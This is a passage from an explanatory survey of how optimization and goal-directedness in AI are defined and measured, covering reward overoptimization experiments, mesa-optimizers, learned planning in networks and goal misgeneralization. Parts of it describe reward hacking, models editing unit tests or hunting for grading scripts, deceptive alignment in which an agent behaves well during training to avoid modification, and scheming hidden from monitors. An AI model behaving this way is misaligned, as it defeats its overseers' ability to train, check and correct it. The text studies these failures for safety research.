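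The definition leaves out effort. One commenter objected that it doesn't count trials, so a robot that goes straight to the right shelf scores the same as one that tries them all. Yudkowsky treated effort as a separate matter, since a problem that one search method can't solve may be trivial for another. Another commenter pointed out that wealth also helps people reach unlikely goals. Yudkowsky answered by distinguishing intelligence from raw bits and defining it as "efficient cross-domain optimization".

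The choice of ranking is a bigger problem, because any sequence of 30 coin tosses scores 30 bits on a ranking that puts that sequence first, much as any policy maximizes a utility function made to fit it. Yudkowsky therefore required that describing what a mind wants and how powerful it is should shorten the whole description of what one observes, which rules out a goal that merely lists the 30 tosses.

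### Recovery from disturbance

Alex Flint proposed a different test in *The ground of optimization* (2020). Flint defines an *optimizing system* as one that tends to move towards a small set of target configurations from anywhere in a larger set, its *basin of attraction*, and still does so after a disturbance. Unlike Yudkowsky's measure, which depends on how improbable the result is, Flint's test depends on whether the system would reach the target set again from a different starting point.

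One of Flint's examples is a short program that finds the square root of 2 by starting from a guess x and repeatedly adjusting it to reduce (x² − 2)². If someone overwrites the guess while the program is running, it usually still reaches the same answer. With the step size in Flint's code, the program reaches √2 from any positive guess below about 15.8, but a negative guess can lead to −√2, and a very large guess makes the values grow without bound.

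A team building a house behaves similarly. If someone removes a wall overnight, the builders put it back. Flint counts the builders, the materials and the site as one system, and doesn't require dividing it into a part that optimizes and a part it acts on. The definition can therefore include a tree, which has no such division but grows back after losing a branch.

### A bottle cap, a ball and a classifier

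Daniel Filan tested definitions like Yudkowsky's in *Bottle caps aren't optimisers* (2018), with an example that came mostly from Abram Demski. Suppose an open bottle in a backpack keeps all its water on one day in 1,024. If we rank outcomes by how much water remains, a cap that keeps all of it in scores 10 bits. But the cap is only a rigid object that someone designed to keep water in. Filan concedes that Yudkowsky can exclude the cap, because describing its shape is simpler than describing the goal we would attribute to it.

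Filan's liver is a harder case because it is complicated and he would earn nothing without it, yet it isn't optimizing his bank balance. In *Frankfurt-style counterexamples for definitions of optimization*, Filan later described the opposite problem, that some optimizers make no difference to the result. For example, a thermostat may control a room's temperature even if a spare would have taken over the moment it failed.

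Flint's definition excludes the bottle cap because the water starts inside the bottle and stays there, which makes the target set no smaller than the basin, and because a drop that gets out doesn't return. The person earning money, together with the surrounding economy, does count as an optimizing system. Flint compares asking whether the liver does the optimizing to asking whether the planet or the star does the orbiting.

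A ball in a bowl rolls back to the bottom after a push, so Flint counts it as a weak optimizing system. Its score in bits depends on the base measure. If we divide the bowl into 1,024 equally likely patches, a ball in the bottom patch scores 10 bits. If the base measure accounts for gravity, the ball is certain to end up there, so it scores 0.

A trained image classifier that picks the right label from 1,024 equally likely ones scores 10 bits per image. But Flint says that a network that identifies faces in a single pass is not an optimizing system. If someone changes a number halfway through the calculation, nothing corrects the error. The training process can be an optimizing system, because gradient descent corrects many disturbances to the parameters. A trained model can also become part of an optimizing system. For example, a coding agent that edits a program until its tests pass will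 repair the program if someone breaks it, even though the model's parameters never change.

### Selection and control

Demski argued in *Selection vs Control* (2019) that people use "optimization" for two things. A *selection* process can generate many candidates, evaluate each one and keep the best. A *control* process, such as a heat-seeking missile, can take only one path through the world, and each decision changes which options remain.

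Counting bits is fairly objective for selection, because the candidates can be counted and a random candidate makes a natural baseline. For a control system such as a guided missile, someone has to decide what the missile might have done instead and how likely each alternative was. The goal also may not appear anywhere inside the controller, so an observer may have to infer it.

The two often occur together. A chess program controls a game, since it can't take back a move, but it chooses each move by selecting among many that it has examined. Demski suspects that selection and control may be two ways to analyze a system more than two kinds of system. (The next section takes up a definition that counts only systems that search internally.)

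### Goodhart's law

Optimization power is used in arguments about AI to explain why an imperfect objective could become dangerous. Developers can't write down exactly what they want, so they optimize a measurable *proxy*. Strong optimization leads to unusual outcomes, where the proxy and the true goal are most likely to differ. According to this argument, more optimization eventually produces worse results on the true goal. This is a version of *Goodhart's law*, the principle that a measure stops being a good measure when it becomes a target.

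A small example from *Optimal Use of Preferences in Artificial Intelligence Algorithms* (2026) shows how this can happen. A model has three possible responses:

| Response | Probability | True quality | Proxy reward |
|---|---|---|---|
| First | 49% | 0.9 | 0.62 |
| Second | 49% | 0.6 | 0.48 |
| Third | 2% | 0.4 | 0.64 |

In the model's ordinary output, the proxy correlates positively with quality. If we draw several responses and keep the one with the highest proxy reward, average quality rises from 0.74 with one draw to 0.84 with four, because the first response usually beats the second. It then falls to 0.76 with 16 draws and 0.47 with 100, because the rare third response appears more often and always has the highest proxy reward.

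But optimizing an imperfect proxy doesn't have to lower true quality. Suppose the proxy equals the true quality plus independent noise, and both follow normal distributions with the same variance. A response that scores 4 points above average on the proxy then has an expected true quality 2 points above average, and one that scores 8 points above average has an expected true quality 4 points above average. Expected true quality rises half as fast as the proxy score, but it never falls. The argument therefore needs a premise about how the proxy's errors behave at the extremes.

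### How far the best of n samples moves a model

To test such a premise, researchers need a measure of how much optimization they applied. In *best-of-n sampling*, a language model writes n responses to a prompt, and a *reward model*, a network trained to predict which responses people prefer, picks the one with the highest score. This is selection in Demski's sense, with the language model's output distribution as the base measure and the reward model's scores as the ranking.

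Researchers usually measure the effect by *KL divergence*, which compares a new distribution P with an old one Q:

KL(P ‖ Q) = Σ P(x) · ln(P(x)/Q(x))

The unit is the *nat*, which is about 1.44 bits. Let u be the share of ordinary responses that score below a given one. For an ordinary response, u is equally likely to be anywhere between 0 and 1. For the best of n, its density is n·uⁿ⁻¹, so the divergence is the average of ln n + (n − 1) ln u under that density. The average of ln u is −1/n, which gives

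KL = ln n − (n − 1)/n

For n = 16 this is 2.77 − 0.94 = 1.84 nats, or about 2.65 bits. A process that always picks at random from the top sixteenth of responses has a higher divergence, log₂ 16 = 4 bits, because the best of 16 samples lands in the top sixteenth only about 64 percent of the time. Yudkowsky's score averages 4.88 bits for the best of 16, but it also averages 1.44 bits for a single random response, whose KL divergence is 0.

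Beirami, Agarwal and colleagues proved in *Theoretical Guarantees on the Best-of-n Alignment Policy* (2024) that the formula is only an upper bound, though many papers had treated it as exact. If a model gives only two answers, each half the time, the divergence cannot exceed ln 2, or 0.69 nats, however large n is, because sampling can at most make the model always give the better answer. The formula is nearly exact when each response is so improbable that the n samples rarely include duplicates, as is often true of long answers. Mroueh extended the bound to other measures of divergence in *Information Theoretic Guarantees For Policy Alignment In Large Language Models* (2024).

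### True reward under increasing optimization

In *Scaling Laws for Reward Model Overoptimization* (2022), Leo Gao, John Schulman and Jacob Hilton measured how optimization affects the true goal. Human judgments are expensive, so a "gold" reward model with 6 billion parameters stood in for people. The researchers used its labels on pairs of responses to train proxy reward models with 3 million to 3 billion parameters. They then optimized language models from the GPT-3 series against a proxy and recorded the gold score.

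With d as the square root of the KL divergence from the initial model, the gold score R followed two curves:

- best-of-n sampling: R = d(α − βd)
- reinforcement learning: R = d(α − β ln d)

The constants α and β depend on the proxy. If α is 1 and β is 0.2, the first curve peaks at d = 2.5, or 6.25 nats, and falls back to the initial model's score at 25 nats. Gao and colleagues attributed β mostly to responses unlike those the proxy was trained on. For example, if longer answers were better in the training data, the proxy may keep rewarding length after it has stopped helping.

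They chose the first formula using data up to n = 1,000, or about 6 nats. They then ran the experiment up to n = 60,000, or about 10 nats, and the formula predicted the result well. β also fell smoothly as the proxy got larger, so they could predict how high the gold score would peak for a proxy of a given size.

Gao and colleagues' results also show the limits of KL divergence as a measure of optimization. Reinforcement learning used much more of it than best-of-n sampling to reach a similar gold score. The divergence can rise because of changes unrelated to reward, and it can barely rise when a small, targeted change alters behavior a lot. Gao and colleagues therefore warned against using KL divergence to compare methods.

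### What later work confirmed and corrected

The reinforcement learning curve also fits *direct alignment* methods, which train a language model on preference data without a separate reward model. *Scaling Laws for Reward Model Overoptimization in Direct Alignment Algorithms* (2024) used GPT-4's judgments in place of a gold score and found that the curve's typical error was half that of a quadratic fit.

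Gao and colleagues had not found a clean rule for how the amount of preference data matters. Aouad, El Gadarri and Farias (2026), in *Revisiting scaling laws for reward optimization*, derived one. They model responses as having independent, normally distributed true rewards with standard deviation σ. With M comparisons and a KL divergence of at most K, no policy can improve the average reward by more than

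σ · √(2 · min(K, ln(1 + 2pM)))

where p is the share of all responses that are relevant to a given prompt. If M is 300,000 and p is 1 percent, the second term is about 8.7, so moving the model further than 8.7 nats can't raise this limit. The data contain too little information about which response is best.

Aouad and colleagues tested the rule with a gold model of 70 billion parameters and proxies of 0.6 to 4 billion. As M rose from 600 to 300,000, the square root of ln M rose only from 2.5 to 3.6, and the peak gold score grew roughly in line with it. For the smallest proxy, ln M without the square root fitted almost as well (an R² of 0.990 against 0.992), but the square root fitted significantly better for the larger two when the labels had no noise. These results cover only best-of-n sampling and an idealized form of reweighting. They have yet to be tested with human preferences or by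 training a policy.

Collecting new feedback and retraining the reward model during optimization also helps. Under simplifying assumptions, Gao and colleagues calculated that splitting the optimization into k rounds adds βd · ln k to the gold score, so going from one round to two adds as much as going from ten to twenty. The survey *Reward Hacking in the Era of Large Models* (2026) also reports that repeated retraining slows overoptimization, with smaller gains each time.

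But the initial rise isn't guaranteed. In *Better Call Reward* (2026), a legal reasoning model was trained on a proxy that favored surface features such as citations and legal jargon. The proxy reward rose from −0.5 to 1.7 over about 15,000 evaluations, while the true reward stayed near zero. Optimizing a proxy can help only if the proxy contains usable information about the goal.

### Errors with heavy tails

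Developers often reduce the reward by a penalty proportional to KL divergence, hoping to keep the model where the reward is reliable. In Gao and colleagues' experiments, the penalty had about the same effect on the gold score as stopping training early. Kwa, Thomas and Garriga-Alonso (2024), in *Catastrophic Goodhart*, proved that the penalty offers no protection against some kinds of error in the reward.

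The proxy reward is U = V + X, where V is the true utility and X is the error. A distribution is *heavy-tailed* if the probability of extreme values shrinks more slowly than any exponential. If the chance that the error exceeds t is 1/t², errors above a million occur once in a trillion responses. A policy that produces them once in 10,000 responses, and otherwise behaves as before, raises its average reward by at least 100. Its KL divergence from the old model is only about 0.002 nats, because the two almost always behave the same way. If the reward were normally distributed, the same divergence could raise the average by at most about 0.06 standard deviations.

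The new policy scores very well on the proxy but is no more useful than the old one. Kwa and colleagues show that such policies exist whenever the reward is heavy-tailed, however small the allowed divergence. If the error and the utility are independent and both light-tailed, and utility has no upper limit, relaxing the penalty makes the best policy's true utility grow without bound.

The two open reward models they examined appeared light-tailed. They also searched for strings that one of them, Starling 7B-alpha, would score unusually highly. Using the best string in 1 percent of responses would have required over 13 nats and raised the average reward by less than 0.03, far too small a gain for that many nats. The theorem doesn't show that training would find such a policy, and its unlimited version can't occur when the reward has a fixed upper limit. A reward with a limit can still mislead,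 as the example with three responses shows. The independence condition is doubtful for real reward models, so light tails alone don't guarantee a good result.

### From model outputs to the world at large

These experiments could yield quantitative predictions because they specified everything that Yudkowsky's definition leaves open. The outcomes were responses to prompts, the initial model supplied the base measure, the proxy supplied the ranking, and a separate gold model measured success. In Carnap's terms, the definition gained exactness and fruitfulness but lost some similarity, because KL divergence measures how far a model has moved, whether or not it moved towards anything.

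The curves are therefore good evidence about one way of optimizing single responses. Gao and colleagues cautioned that the curves might not hold for models capable enough to manipulate the proxy deliberately, which the models they tested were not. The models discussed earlier that edited unit tests or searched for grading scripts may already be outside the tested range.

The divergence also can't measure a model's effect on the world. Suppose an AI agent deletes a customer's database in one run out of 1,000, and training makes it do so in every run but leaves it otherwise the same. The divergence is ln 1,000, or about 6.9 nats, which is within the range where best-of-n sampling can still improve responses. Training an agent to write all its reports in rhyming couplets could produce a much larger divergence and do no damage.

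Marklund, Infanger and Van Roy (2026), in *Consequentialist Objectives and Catastrophe*, try to prove a version of Goodhart's law for the world itself. They imagine an agent that knows its environment and perfectly maximizes a fixed proxy, which depends only on outcomes. An outcome may be an entire future history. In their simplest case, each outcome is either safe or unsafe. Let s be the share of outcomes that are safe, a the chance that any particular outcome is attainable, and v the probability of safety that the designer wants. The proxy must then contain at least this many bits of information about what the designer values:

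(1/a) · [v log₂(v/s) + (1 − v) log₂((1 − v)/(1 − s))]

The factor 1/a arises because a safe outcome is useless if the agent can't bring it about, so the proxy has to cover many alternatives. With less information than this, the agent does worse than a random agent, which is too incompetent to do much harm. But if the agent optimizes weakly enough, even a poor proxy can improve on random behavior. Marklund and colleagues call this Goldilocks' law, and it resembles the rise and fall that Gao and colleagues measured.

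Whether the required information could be obtained depends on numbers that nobody knows. If one outcome in a million is safe, one in a billion is attainable and v is one half, the bound is about 9 billion bits, or just over a gigabyte. That would be a lot to learn about human values, but it isn't obviously impossible. Marklund and colleagues suggest a far larger figure for a coding agent, because writing down a single outcome might take terabytes and the proxy might have to cover millions or billions of outcomes. But identifying some safe outcome takes much less information than writing one down in full, unless safe outcomes are astronomically rare.

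The proof also assumes that the values of different outcomes are independent, so learning that one future is good gives no information about another that differs only in the color of a door. A second theorem allows perfect generalization within groups of similar outcomes but none between groups. But people generalize between very different situations, for instance when they apply a rule against killing to a case they have never encountered, and a reward model may learn to do so too.

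Marklund and colleagues write that their results apply to any objective that modern AI development produces. But an agent trained on an objective doesn't necessarily maximize it. They acknowledge that developers usually stop training early and then deploy a model with fixed parameters, which doesn't explicitly optimize such an objective. The model might still behave as if it did, and they leave open the conditions under which such a model is safe.

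## The definition of an optimizer as a system that searches internally

A model with fixed parameters can still optimize while it runs, if training has built a search procedure into it. In *Risks from Learned Optimization in Advanced Machine Learning Systems*, Hubinger, van Merwijk and colleagues (2019) call a system an optimizer if it searches internally through possible outputs, plans or strategies for those that score high on an objective it explicitly represents.

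### What the definition requires

A car's navigation program fits the definition. Its options are the possible routes, its objective is a short travel time, and a programmer can point to the code that adds up the minutes and compares the totals. A printed list of the fastest route between every pair of towns would give the same directions, but it is not an optimizer, because nothing in it compares routes. Whoever compiled the list did the optimizing, just as the designer of a bottle cap did. Yudkowsky's count of bits would give the program and the list the same score, because it measures only the result.

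The words "explicitly represents" are the hardest to apply to a neural network, because it has no labeled lines of code. One workable test is to change something inside the network and see whether the same search then finds options that suit a different objective. Replacing minutes with kilometers in the navigation program would have this effect. Finding that a network represents its own future moves isn't enough, because that reveals a plan but not the standard by which the network chose it. Hubinger and colleagues themselves say there is no general, precise definition of "optimizer", which makes it hard to decide whether a given model is one.

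### From a learned search to an unintended goal

Training is itself a search through possible settings of a network's parameters. If it produces a model that also searches, Hubinger and colleagues call that model a *mesa-optimizer*. The prefix "mesa", from a Greek counterpart to "meta", indicates that the model is one level below the training process. They argue in four steps that such a model could be dangerous.

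| Step | Does it need an internal search? |
|---|---|
| On varied and difficult tasks, training produces a model that searches for actions that serve an objective inside it. | Yes, this is the claim that the search exists. |
| Training scores only what the model does, so the model's objective may be any that leads to well-scored actions in training. | No, the same problem arises for learned habits. |
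| In a new situation where this objective conflicts with the training objective, the model skillfully pursues its own. | Not strictly, but a search would explain why the skill carries over. |
| If the model cares about what happens after training and understands how training works, it behaves as training requires until it expects no more changes to its parameters. | It needs to weigh future consequences, though a very small search could do that. |

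In one of their examples, an agent earns reward for reaching doors in a maze, and every door in training is red. An agent that seeks doors and one that seeks red things earn the same reward in training. In a maze with blue doors and some red furniture, the first would go to the doors and the second to the furniture.

Training may even favor a substitute objective because it saves computation. If people cared only about spreading their genes, a child would have to work out that stubbing a toe slightly lowers the chance of having children twenty years later. A child who dislikes pain has a reason to avoid stubbing a toe without working that out.

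The argument also assumes a system that searches will have a coherent objective. Hubinger and colleagues consider this assumption reasonable but say it is unclear whether search is necessary or sufficient for having a coherent objective. In 2019 they expected mesa-optimizers to appear mainly in systems more advanced than any that existed then. Researchers have since looked for learned search inside several networks.

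### Look-ahead in a chess network

The chess engine Leela Chess Zero combines a neural network with a search program that its developers wrote. In *Evidence of Learned Look-Ahead in a Chess-Playing Neural Network*, Jenner, Kapur and colleagues (2024) studied the network without the search program. The network takes a position and gives a probability for each legal move. They used about 22,500 puzzles that this network solved and a weaker one did not.

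They replaced the network's *activations*, the numbers it computes on the way to its answer, with those from a slightly altered position, one square at a time. In one of the later layers, replacing the activations for the square where the player's following move would land lowered the log odds of the correct first move by 1.88 on average, enough to reduce a probability of 50 percent to 13 percent. The largest effect among 61 less relevant squares averaged 0.55. A simple classifier could also identify the player's following move from the activations with 92 percent accuracy, compared with 15 percent for an untrained copy of the network.

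So the network takes a later move into account when choosing the first. Jenner and colleagues did not test whether it compares several lines of play, which a search would have to do. *Understanding the learned look-ahead behavior of chess neural networks* (Cruz, 2025) reports evidence that it considers several lines and can process positions up to seven moves ahead.

Neither result locates an objective. Jenner and colleagues' interventions disrupted information about moves rather than a standard for judging them. The network has a second output that estimates who will win, but its developers added it deliberately, and the network does not always choose the move with the best estimate.

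### Plans in a box-pushing game

In the puzzle game Sokoban, the player pushes boxes onto targets and can't pull them, so a careless push can make a level unsolvable. In *Interpreting Emergent Planning in Model-Free Reinforcement Learning*, Bush, Chung and colleagues (2025) studied a network that had learned the game from reward, without a built-in model of how the game works. They trained classifiers to predict from the network's activations where the agent would later step and in which direction it would push each box.

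Together these readings looked like a plan. Chains of arrows grew forward from the boxes and backward from the targets, and changed when a route was blocked. The plans improved when the researchers made the agent wait five steps before acting.

The researchers then changed the agent's plans. In 200 levels with a short path and a long path to the boxes, they added the pattern for "never step here" to squares on the short path and a pattern pointing towards the long path. When they did this in the network's third layer, the agent took the long path and solved the level 98.8 percent of the time, compared with 27.8 percent for random patterns. Similar changes to a box's planned route succeeded 80.6 percent of the time, compared with 4.1 percent for random patterns.

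*Planning in a recurrent neural network that plays Sokoban* (Taufeeque, Quirke and colleagues, 2024) reports that a network of the same design held a plan that predicted actions about 50 steps ahead. *Path Channels and Plan Extension Kernels* (Taufeeque, Tucker and colleagues, 2025) explains much of how the network builds its plans. Some of its weights extend a path one square at a time. Obstacles contribute negative values, which spread back along the path and erase its last few steps so that an alternative can form. Where two paths conflict, the one with stronger activations suppresses the other. When the researchers multiplied the path-extending weights by 1.4, an agent that had trained only on 10 × 10 boards solved a 40 × 40 level.

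This is good evidence of search, because the network forms candidate routes, discards some and acts on the one that remains. Its objective is harder to find. The network marks where the targets are and plans backward from them, but preferences such as the one for straight paths lie in the relative sizes of the weights that build the plan. Changing the objective would mean making the same planner work toward something else, such as pushing boxes into corners, and rewriting a route or strengthening the planner doesn't do that.

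### Planned words in language models

A language model produces text one piece at a time, but it may prepare for a word well before writing it. In *Latent Planning Emerges with Scale*, Hanna and Ameisen (2026) count something as a plan only if it causes the model both to write the later word and to choose earlier words that lead up to it. They point out that a classifier could probably predict the later outputs of a model that writes 0, 2, 4, 6 and so on, although the task requires no planning, so decoding a later word from the activations doesn't prove that the model planned it. *Where's the Plan?* (2026) similarly distinguishes information that a classifier can detect from activations that influence the text.

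In 2025 Jack Lindsey and colleagues at Anthropic found both effects in Claude 3.5 Haiku. When the first line of a couplet ended in "grab it", the model activated representations of "rabbit" and "habit" before starting the second line, and then wrote a line about a starving rabbit. The researchers also injected "rabbit" or "green" into 25 other poems. The next line ended with the injected word 70 percent of the time, and the model often reshaped the whole line to fit it.

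Hanna and Ameisen tested five Qwen-3 models with 0.6 to 14 billion parameters. To continue "Someone who handles financial records is", a model has to choose between "a" and "an" before it writes "accountant". Features representing the planned word were already active at that point. Setting such features to zero made "an" less likely, and multiplying them by five made it more likely when the model had chosen wrongly. Only the largest model reliably chose "an" when it was correct.

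Rhyming couplets showed less planning. Changing the rhyme features made the largest model end its line with the new rhyme about 40 percent of the time, but the words before the rhyme led up to it no better than the original ones had. Hanna and Ameisen conclude that planning improves with model size but consists of separate mechanisms for separate tasks. Their method needs auxiliary networks that few large open models have. In *What's the plan?*, Maar, Paperno and colleagues (2026) propose much simpler tests of implicit planning and apply them to rhymes and question answering.

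Choosing between "rabbit" and "habit" could be a very small search. But the criterion, that the word must rhyme and make sense, comes from the poem and no longer applies when the poem ends. The argument about mesa-optimizers requires an objective that training has built into the model and that persists across tasks, and these experiments didn't test for one. They also used models much weaker than the best ones of late 2026, which may plan further ahead.

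### Reasoning that a model writes out

Current models do much of their planning in text. Suppose a company asks an AI agent to cut its computing bill, and the agent writes down three options, estimates how much each would save and picks the one with the highest estimate. If the text counts as part of the system, the agent has searched among options using an objective represented in words. *The Algorithm Is Not the Behavior* (Sandmann, Lapuschkin and Samek, 2025) similarly describes a reasoning model as a policy that guides a search through possible chains of thought.

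Such reasoning meets the definition if it compares options and the comparison determines the choice. A long multiplication written out step by step doesn't meet it, because it compares no options. Researchers can test the second condition by editing the comparison. If they change the estimated savings, or replace "cheapest" with "most reliable", the agent's choice should change accordingly. If the agent picks the same option regardless, it probably made the choice in some other way and wrote the comparison to justify it.

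But this gives only limited support to the argument about mesa-optimizers, because the agent's objective came from the company and the next user will give it another. Evidence that training left the agent with an objective would have to come from many tasks, for instance from the criteria it adopts when nobody has given it any. Written comparisons are also easier to supervise than unwritten ones. Hanna and Ameisen study unwritten planning partly because it could let a model scheme without alerting anyone who monitors its text.

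### Many tendencies instead of one objective

A network can search and still have no single objective. According to this objection, training produces many tendencies, each active in certain contexts, like the trash-grabbing rule in Turner's robot. If a network has learned to search, the result of the search is one of several influences on its behavior.

Sandmann and colleagues found a clear example in Leela's network. They calculated which move the network would choose if it stopped after each of its 15 layers. In 8,648 puzzles, an intermediate layer favored the winning move but the final output did not, usually because the network replaced a sacrifice or an attack with a quiet move. Look-ahead was working normally in these puzzles. In 97 percent of them, the network's estimate of its chance of winning was higher after the correct move than after the one it chose.

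The researchers suspected that a learned preference for safe play was overriding the look-ahead. They changed the activations in a late layer so that the network put less weight on the opponent's threats, and it then solved 71.7 percent of these puzzles. The developers had trained the network to match the moves favored by the engine's search program, which gives the correct move 93.1 percent of the weight on average in these positions, so they had not rewarded this excessive caution. Playing safe probably worked well in training, and the network carried the habit over to rare positions where it was a mistake.

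Hubinger and colleagues' account of varied tasks suggests a reply. Suppose training can supply P bits of optimization and the model faces N kinds of situation, each requiring its own policy. Giving the model the ability to add x bits by searching on the spot uses up f(x) of the P bits, and training spreads the rest evenly over the N kinds of situation. Each then receives

(P − f(x))/N + x

Suppose P is 1,000 and f(x) is x². With 10 kinds of situation, the best x is 5, and each situation receives 102.5 bits, of which 97.5 come from stored rules. With 60 kinds, the best x is 30, and stored rules supply less than 2 of the 31.7 bits. Search should therefore become more important as tasks become more varied.

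This toy model assumes that different situations have nothing in common. In practice, one tendency, such as caution in chess, can be useful in thousands of positions and so remain strong. The reply also gives a reason to expect more search, but not a single objective behind it, since a model could search for a rhyme in one context and a short route in another. The complete chess engine is better evidence for the reply, because it finds the overlooked moves when its search program has enough time. A long search can therefore correct a misleading tendency, although here the developers supplied both the search and its objective.

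### Pursuing the wrong goal, whatever is inside

Some researchers describe the danger without referring to a network's internals. *The Veto Variable* (2026) cites a 2022 paper by Langosco and colleagues, who demonstrated *goal misgeneralization*, in which an agent facing situations unlike those in training keeps its skills but uses them to pursue the wrong goal. In their best-known example, described earlier, the agent kept running to the right after the experimenters moved the coin. Falling into pits would have shown only a loss of skill, but the agent still played well and ignored the coin.

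*The Impossibility of Eliciting Latent Knowledge* (2026) makes the definition more exact by requiring that the agent still be able to pursue some goal other than the intended one in the new situations. The threshold for failure can still be vague. *A Definition of Catastrophic Performance* (2026) points out that an earlier definition requires the agent to receive a low reward but doesn't specify how low.

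*Mitigating Goal Misgeneralization via Minimax Regret* (2025) tests a possible remedy, which is to train the agent to minimize its largest *regret*. Regret is the difference between the best possible reward in a level and the reward the agent gets. Suppose the coin is away from the right-hand end in one training level out of 1,000, and an agent that runs right gets 0 there instead of 1. It loses only 0.001 reward per level on average, so ordinary training may leave this behavior unchanged. Training that minimizes the largest regret would concentrate on the rare level, where the regret is 1.

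The paper proves that goal misgeneralization can occur when training comes close to maximizing average reward, but not when it comes close to minimizing the largest regret. In grid-world experiments, training on randomly generated levels produced goal misgeneralization. Existing regret-based methods were more robust, though they did not always find the ideal policy. Regret-based training also needs levels in which the intended goal and its substitute conflict, and developers may not think of every substitute.

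Goal misgeneralization supports much of the argument about mesa-optimizers without assuming any internal search. It shows that a trained agent can skillfully pursue something its developers did not intend, even when they rewarded the right thing. But the coin agent was tested on levels that differed from its training levels mainly in where the coin was, so the experiment gives little reason to expect an agent to remain skillful in very unfamiliar surroundings, where it would have to work out new ways of reaching its goal.

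### Deception and sudden change

The behavioral definition also leaves out the most alarming prediction, that an agent may behave well in training to avoid being modified. In an example by Hubinger and colleagues, an agent moves through a small grid five times. Its developers want it to go to corner A, but its own objective is to reach corner B as often as possible over all five runs. The developers can modify it after the first run and after the second, but not later. If it goes to B on the first run, they will make it seek A from then on, so it reaches B only once. If it goes to A on the first two runs and to B on the rest, it reaches B three times. An agent that understands this will go to A during training and switch to B on the third run, although nothing in the grid has changed.

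An observer could call the third run goal misgeneralization afterwards, but would have had no reason to expect it from the definition, and the first two runs would look exactly like those of an agent that wanted to reach A. Hubinger and colleagues call this *deceptive alignment* and give three conditions for it. The model must have an objective that extends beyond the next change to its parameters, know what training selects for, and expect the threat of modification to end. A model that meets these conditions needs to compare only two plans, and could do so in writing.

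The late snapshot of o3 that Højmark and colleagues tested probably met the second condition, since it acted on its beliefs about the grader. Their experiments don't show whether it met the other two.

If training had tied a network's good behavior to signs that someone was watching, the network could also behave well only under supervision, even if it had many tendencies and no overall objective. Without those signs, it might become careless in some tasks and stay reliable in others, whereas a model with a single hidden objective could use all its abilities to pursue that objective at once.

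## Measures of how goal-directed a system is

An observer who can't look inside a network can still ask how well a goal predicts what it does. The philosopher Daniel Dennett based his account of the mind on this question. He describes three ways to predict what a system will do: calculate it from the system's parts and the laws of physics (the *physical stance*), rely on what its makers built it to do (the *design stance*), or treat it as a rational agent and work out what such an agent would do given its beliefs and desires (the *intentional stance*). For Dennett, a system has goals to the extent that the intentional stance helps to predict it. Several researchers have tried to quantify that extent.

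### Agents and devices

*Agents and Devices* (Orseau, McGill and Legg, 2018) compares two ways of explaining a system's behavior. A *device* is a rule that gives the next output directly from what has happened so far. An *agent* is a utility function together with the assumption that the system usually takes the action that scores highest on it. A falling stone is easier to predict as a device, because a desire to reach the ground doesn't explain why it falls in a parabola. A thermostat is about equally easy to describe either way. The network that proposes moves in the go program AlphaGo is much easier to describe as an agent, because "it wants to win" is far shorter than a list of the network's parameters. This holds even when the network runs without any search, so a system can be an agent under this definition without being an optimizer in Hubinger and colleagues' sense, which requires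 search.

The method gives each kind of explanation a prior probability of one half and applies Bayes' rule:

P(agent | behavior) = P(behavior | agent) / [P(behavior | agent) + P(behavior | device)]

Orseau and colleagues tested this method on a triangle moving through a small maze with four colored balloons. In the agent explanations, the triangle wanted to reach one of the balloons. In the device explanations, each move depended on the previous move and the kind of cell ahead. Both kinds of explanation allowed for errors. The table gives the negative natural logarithm of the probability each explanation assigned to the moves, so a lower number means a better prediction.

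| Path of the triangle | Device | Agent |
|---|---|---|
| Runs in circles for 25 steps | 18.0 | 37.5 |
| Goes straight to the magenta balloon | 18.2 | 11.3 |
| Reaches the blue balloon in 66 steps, though 36 would do | 83.5 | 72.0 |
| Moves at random for 100 steps | 141.6 | 144.1 |
| Heads for one balloon, then turns to another | 64.5 | 92.1 |
| The same path, if agents may change their goal | 64.5 | 30.3 |

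The straight path favors the agent explanation by about 940 to 1, and the clumsy path to the blue balloon favors it by almost 100,000 to 1. The clumsy path supplied more evidence because it was longer and harder to explain as a set of reactions, not because the triangle was more determined. The last two rows describe identical behavior, but the conclusion reverses when the observer considers agents that can change their minds.

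The result also depends on which devices are considered. If they include every computable rule, weighted by simplicity as in the Legg-Hutter score, then one of them is a program that plans towards goals. Any agent can therefore be redescribed as a device using a fixed number of extra bits, so the odds in favor of "agent" can never rise above a fixed limit. Orseau and colleagues suggest penalizing devices for computation time. But then almost everything may look like an agent, because the agent explanation isn't penalized for the time spent planning, so they propose a further penalty on agents.

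### Whether the system would have acted differently

In *Discovering Agents*, Kenton, Kumar and colleagues (2022) object that a method which looks only at actual behavior may count a rock as an agent if the rock happens to be the right size to block a pipe, since it does what an agent trying to stop the water would do. They propose that an agent is a system that would change its policy if its actions had different effects. The rock is not an agent by this definition, because it would not change if the pipe were wider.

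In their main example, a mouse stands on the middle of three squares and steps left or right. The floor is icy, so the mouse lands where it intended 75 percent of the time and otherwise slips the opposite way. The cheese is on the right 90 percent of the time. Stepping right therefore gets the cheese with probability 0.75 × 0.9 + 0.25 × 0.1 = 0.70, and stepping left with probability 0.30. An experimenter then moves the cheese so that it is usually on the left, or makes the ice so slippery that the mouse usually goes the wrong way. If the mouse starts stepping left once it has had time to learn about the change, it is an agent by this criterion.

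The same kind of experiment can distinguish a goal from a means to it. Suppose a lottery decides whether the mouse gets the cheese, regardless of where the mouse ends up. A mouse that wants only cheese should stop responding to changes in the ice, while one that likes the right-hand square should keep responding.

A thermostat fails the test because, if someone replaced the heater with a cooler, it would keep switching the cooler on in a cold room. The thermostat together with its designers passes, because they would have wired it differently had they known about the swap. Similarly, Kenton and colleagues conclude that in reinforcement learning a trained policy with fixed parameters generally isn't an agent, since it doesn't adapt to a change in what its actions do, but the training process that produced it is. The verdict is less clear for language models, because a model with fixed parameters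 may still adapt when the prompt explains that two commands have swapped their effects. It could therefore pass the test for changes it can read about and fail for changes that only retraining would reveal.

### Maximum entropy goal-directedness

Kenton and colleagues' criterion gives a yes-or-no answer, and it requires the modeler to label some variables as the mechanisms behind others. In *Measuring Goal-Directedness*, MacDermott, Fox and colleagues (2024) point out that the same system, such as a mouse, can pass or fail depending on whether the modeler has included those labels. Their own measure, *maximum entropy goal-directedness* (MEG), needs no such labels and gives a number. It measures how much better one can predict a policy by assuming it pursues a given utility function than by guessing at random.

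This requires a prediction of how an imperfect pursuer of that utility function would act. For each level of expected utility, MacDermott and colleagues use the most random policy that achieves it, so as to assume nothing beyond the level of success. When there is a single decision, that policy chooses action d in situation s with probability

π_β(d | s) = exp(β · E[U | d, s]) / Σ exp(β · E[U | d′, s])

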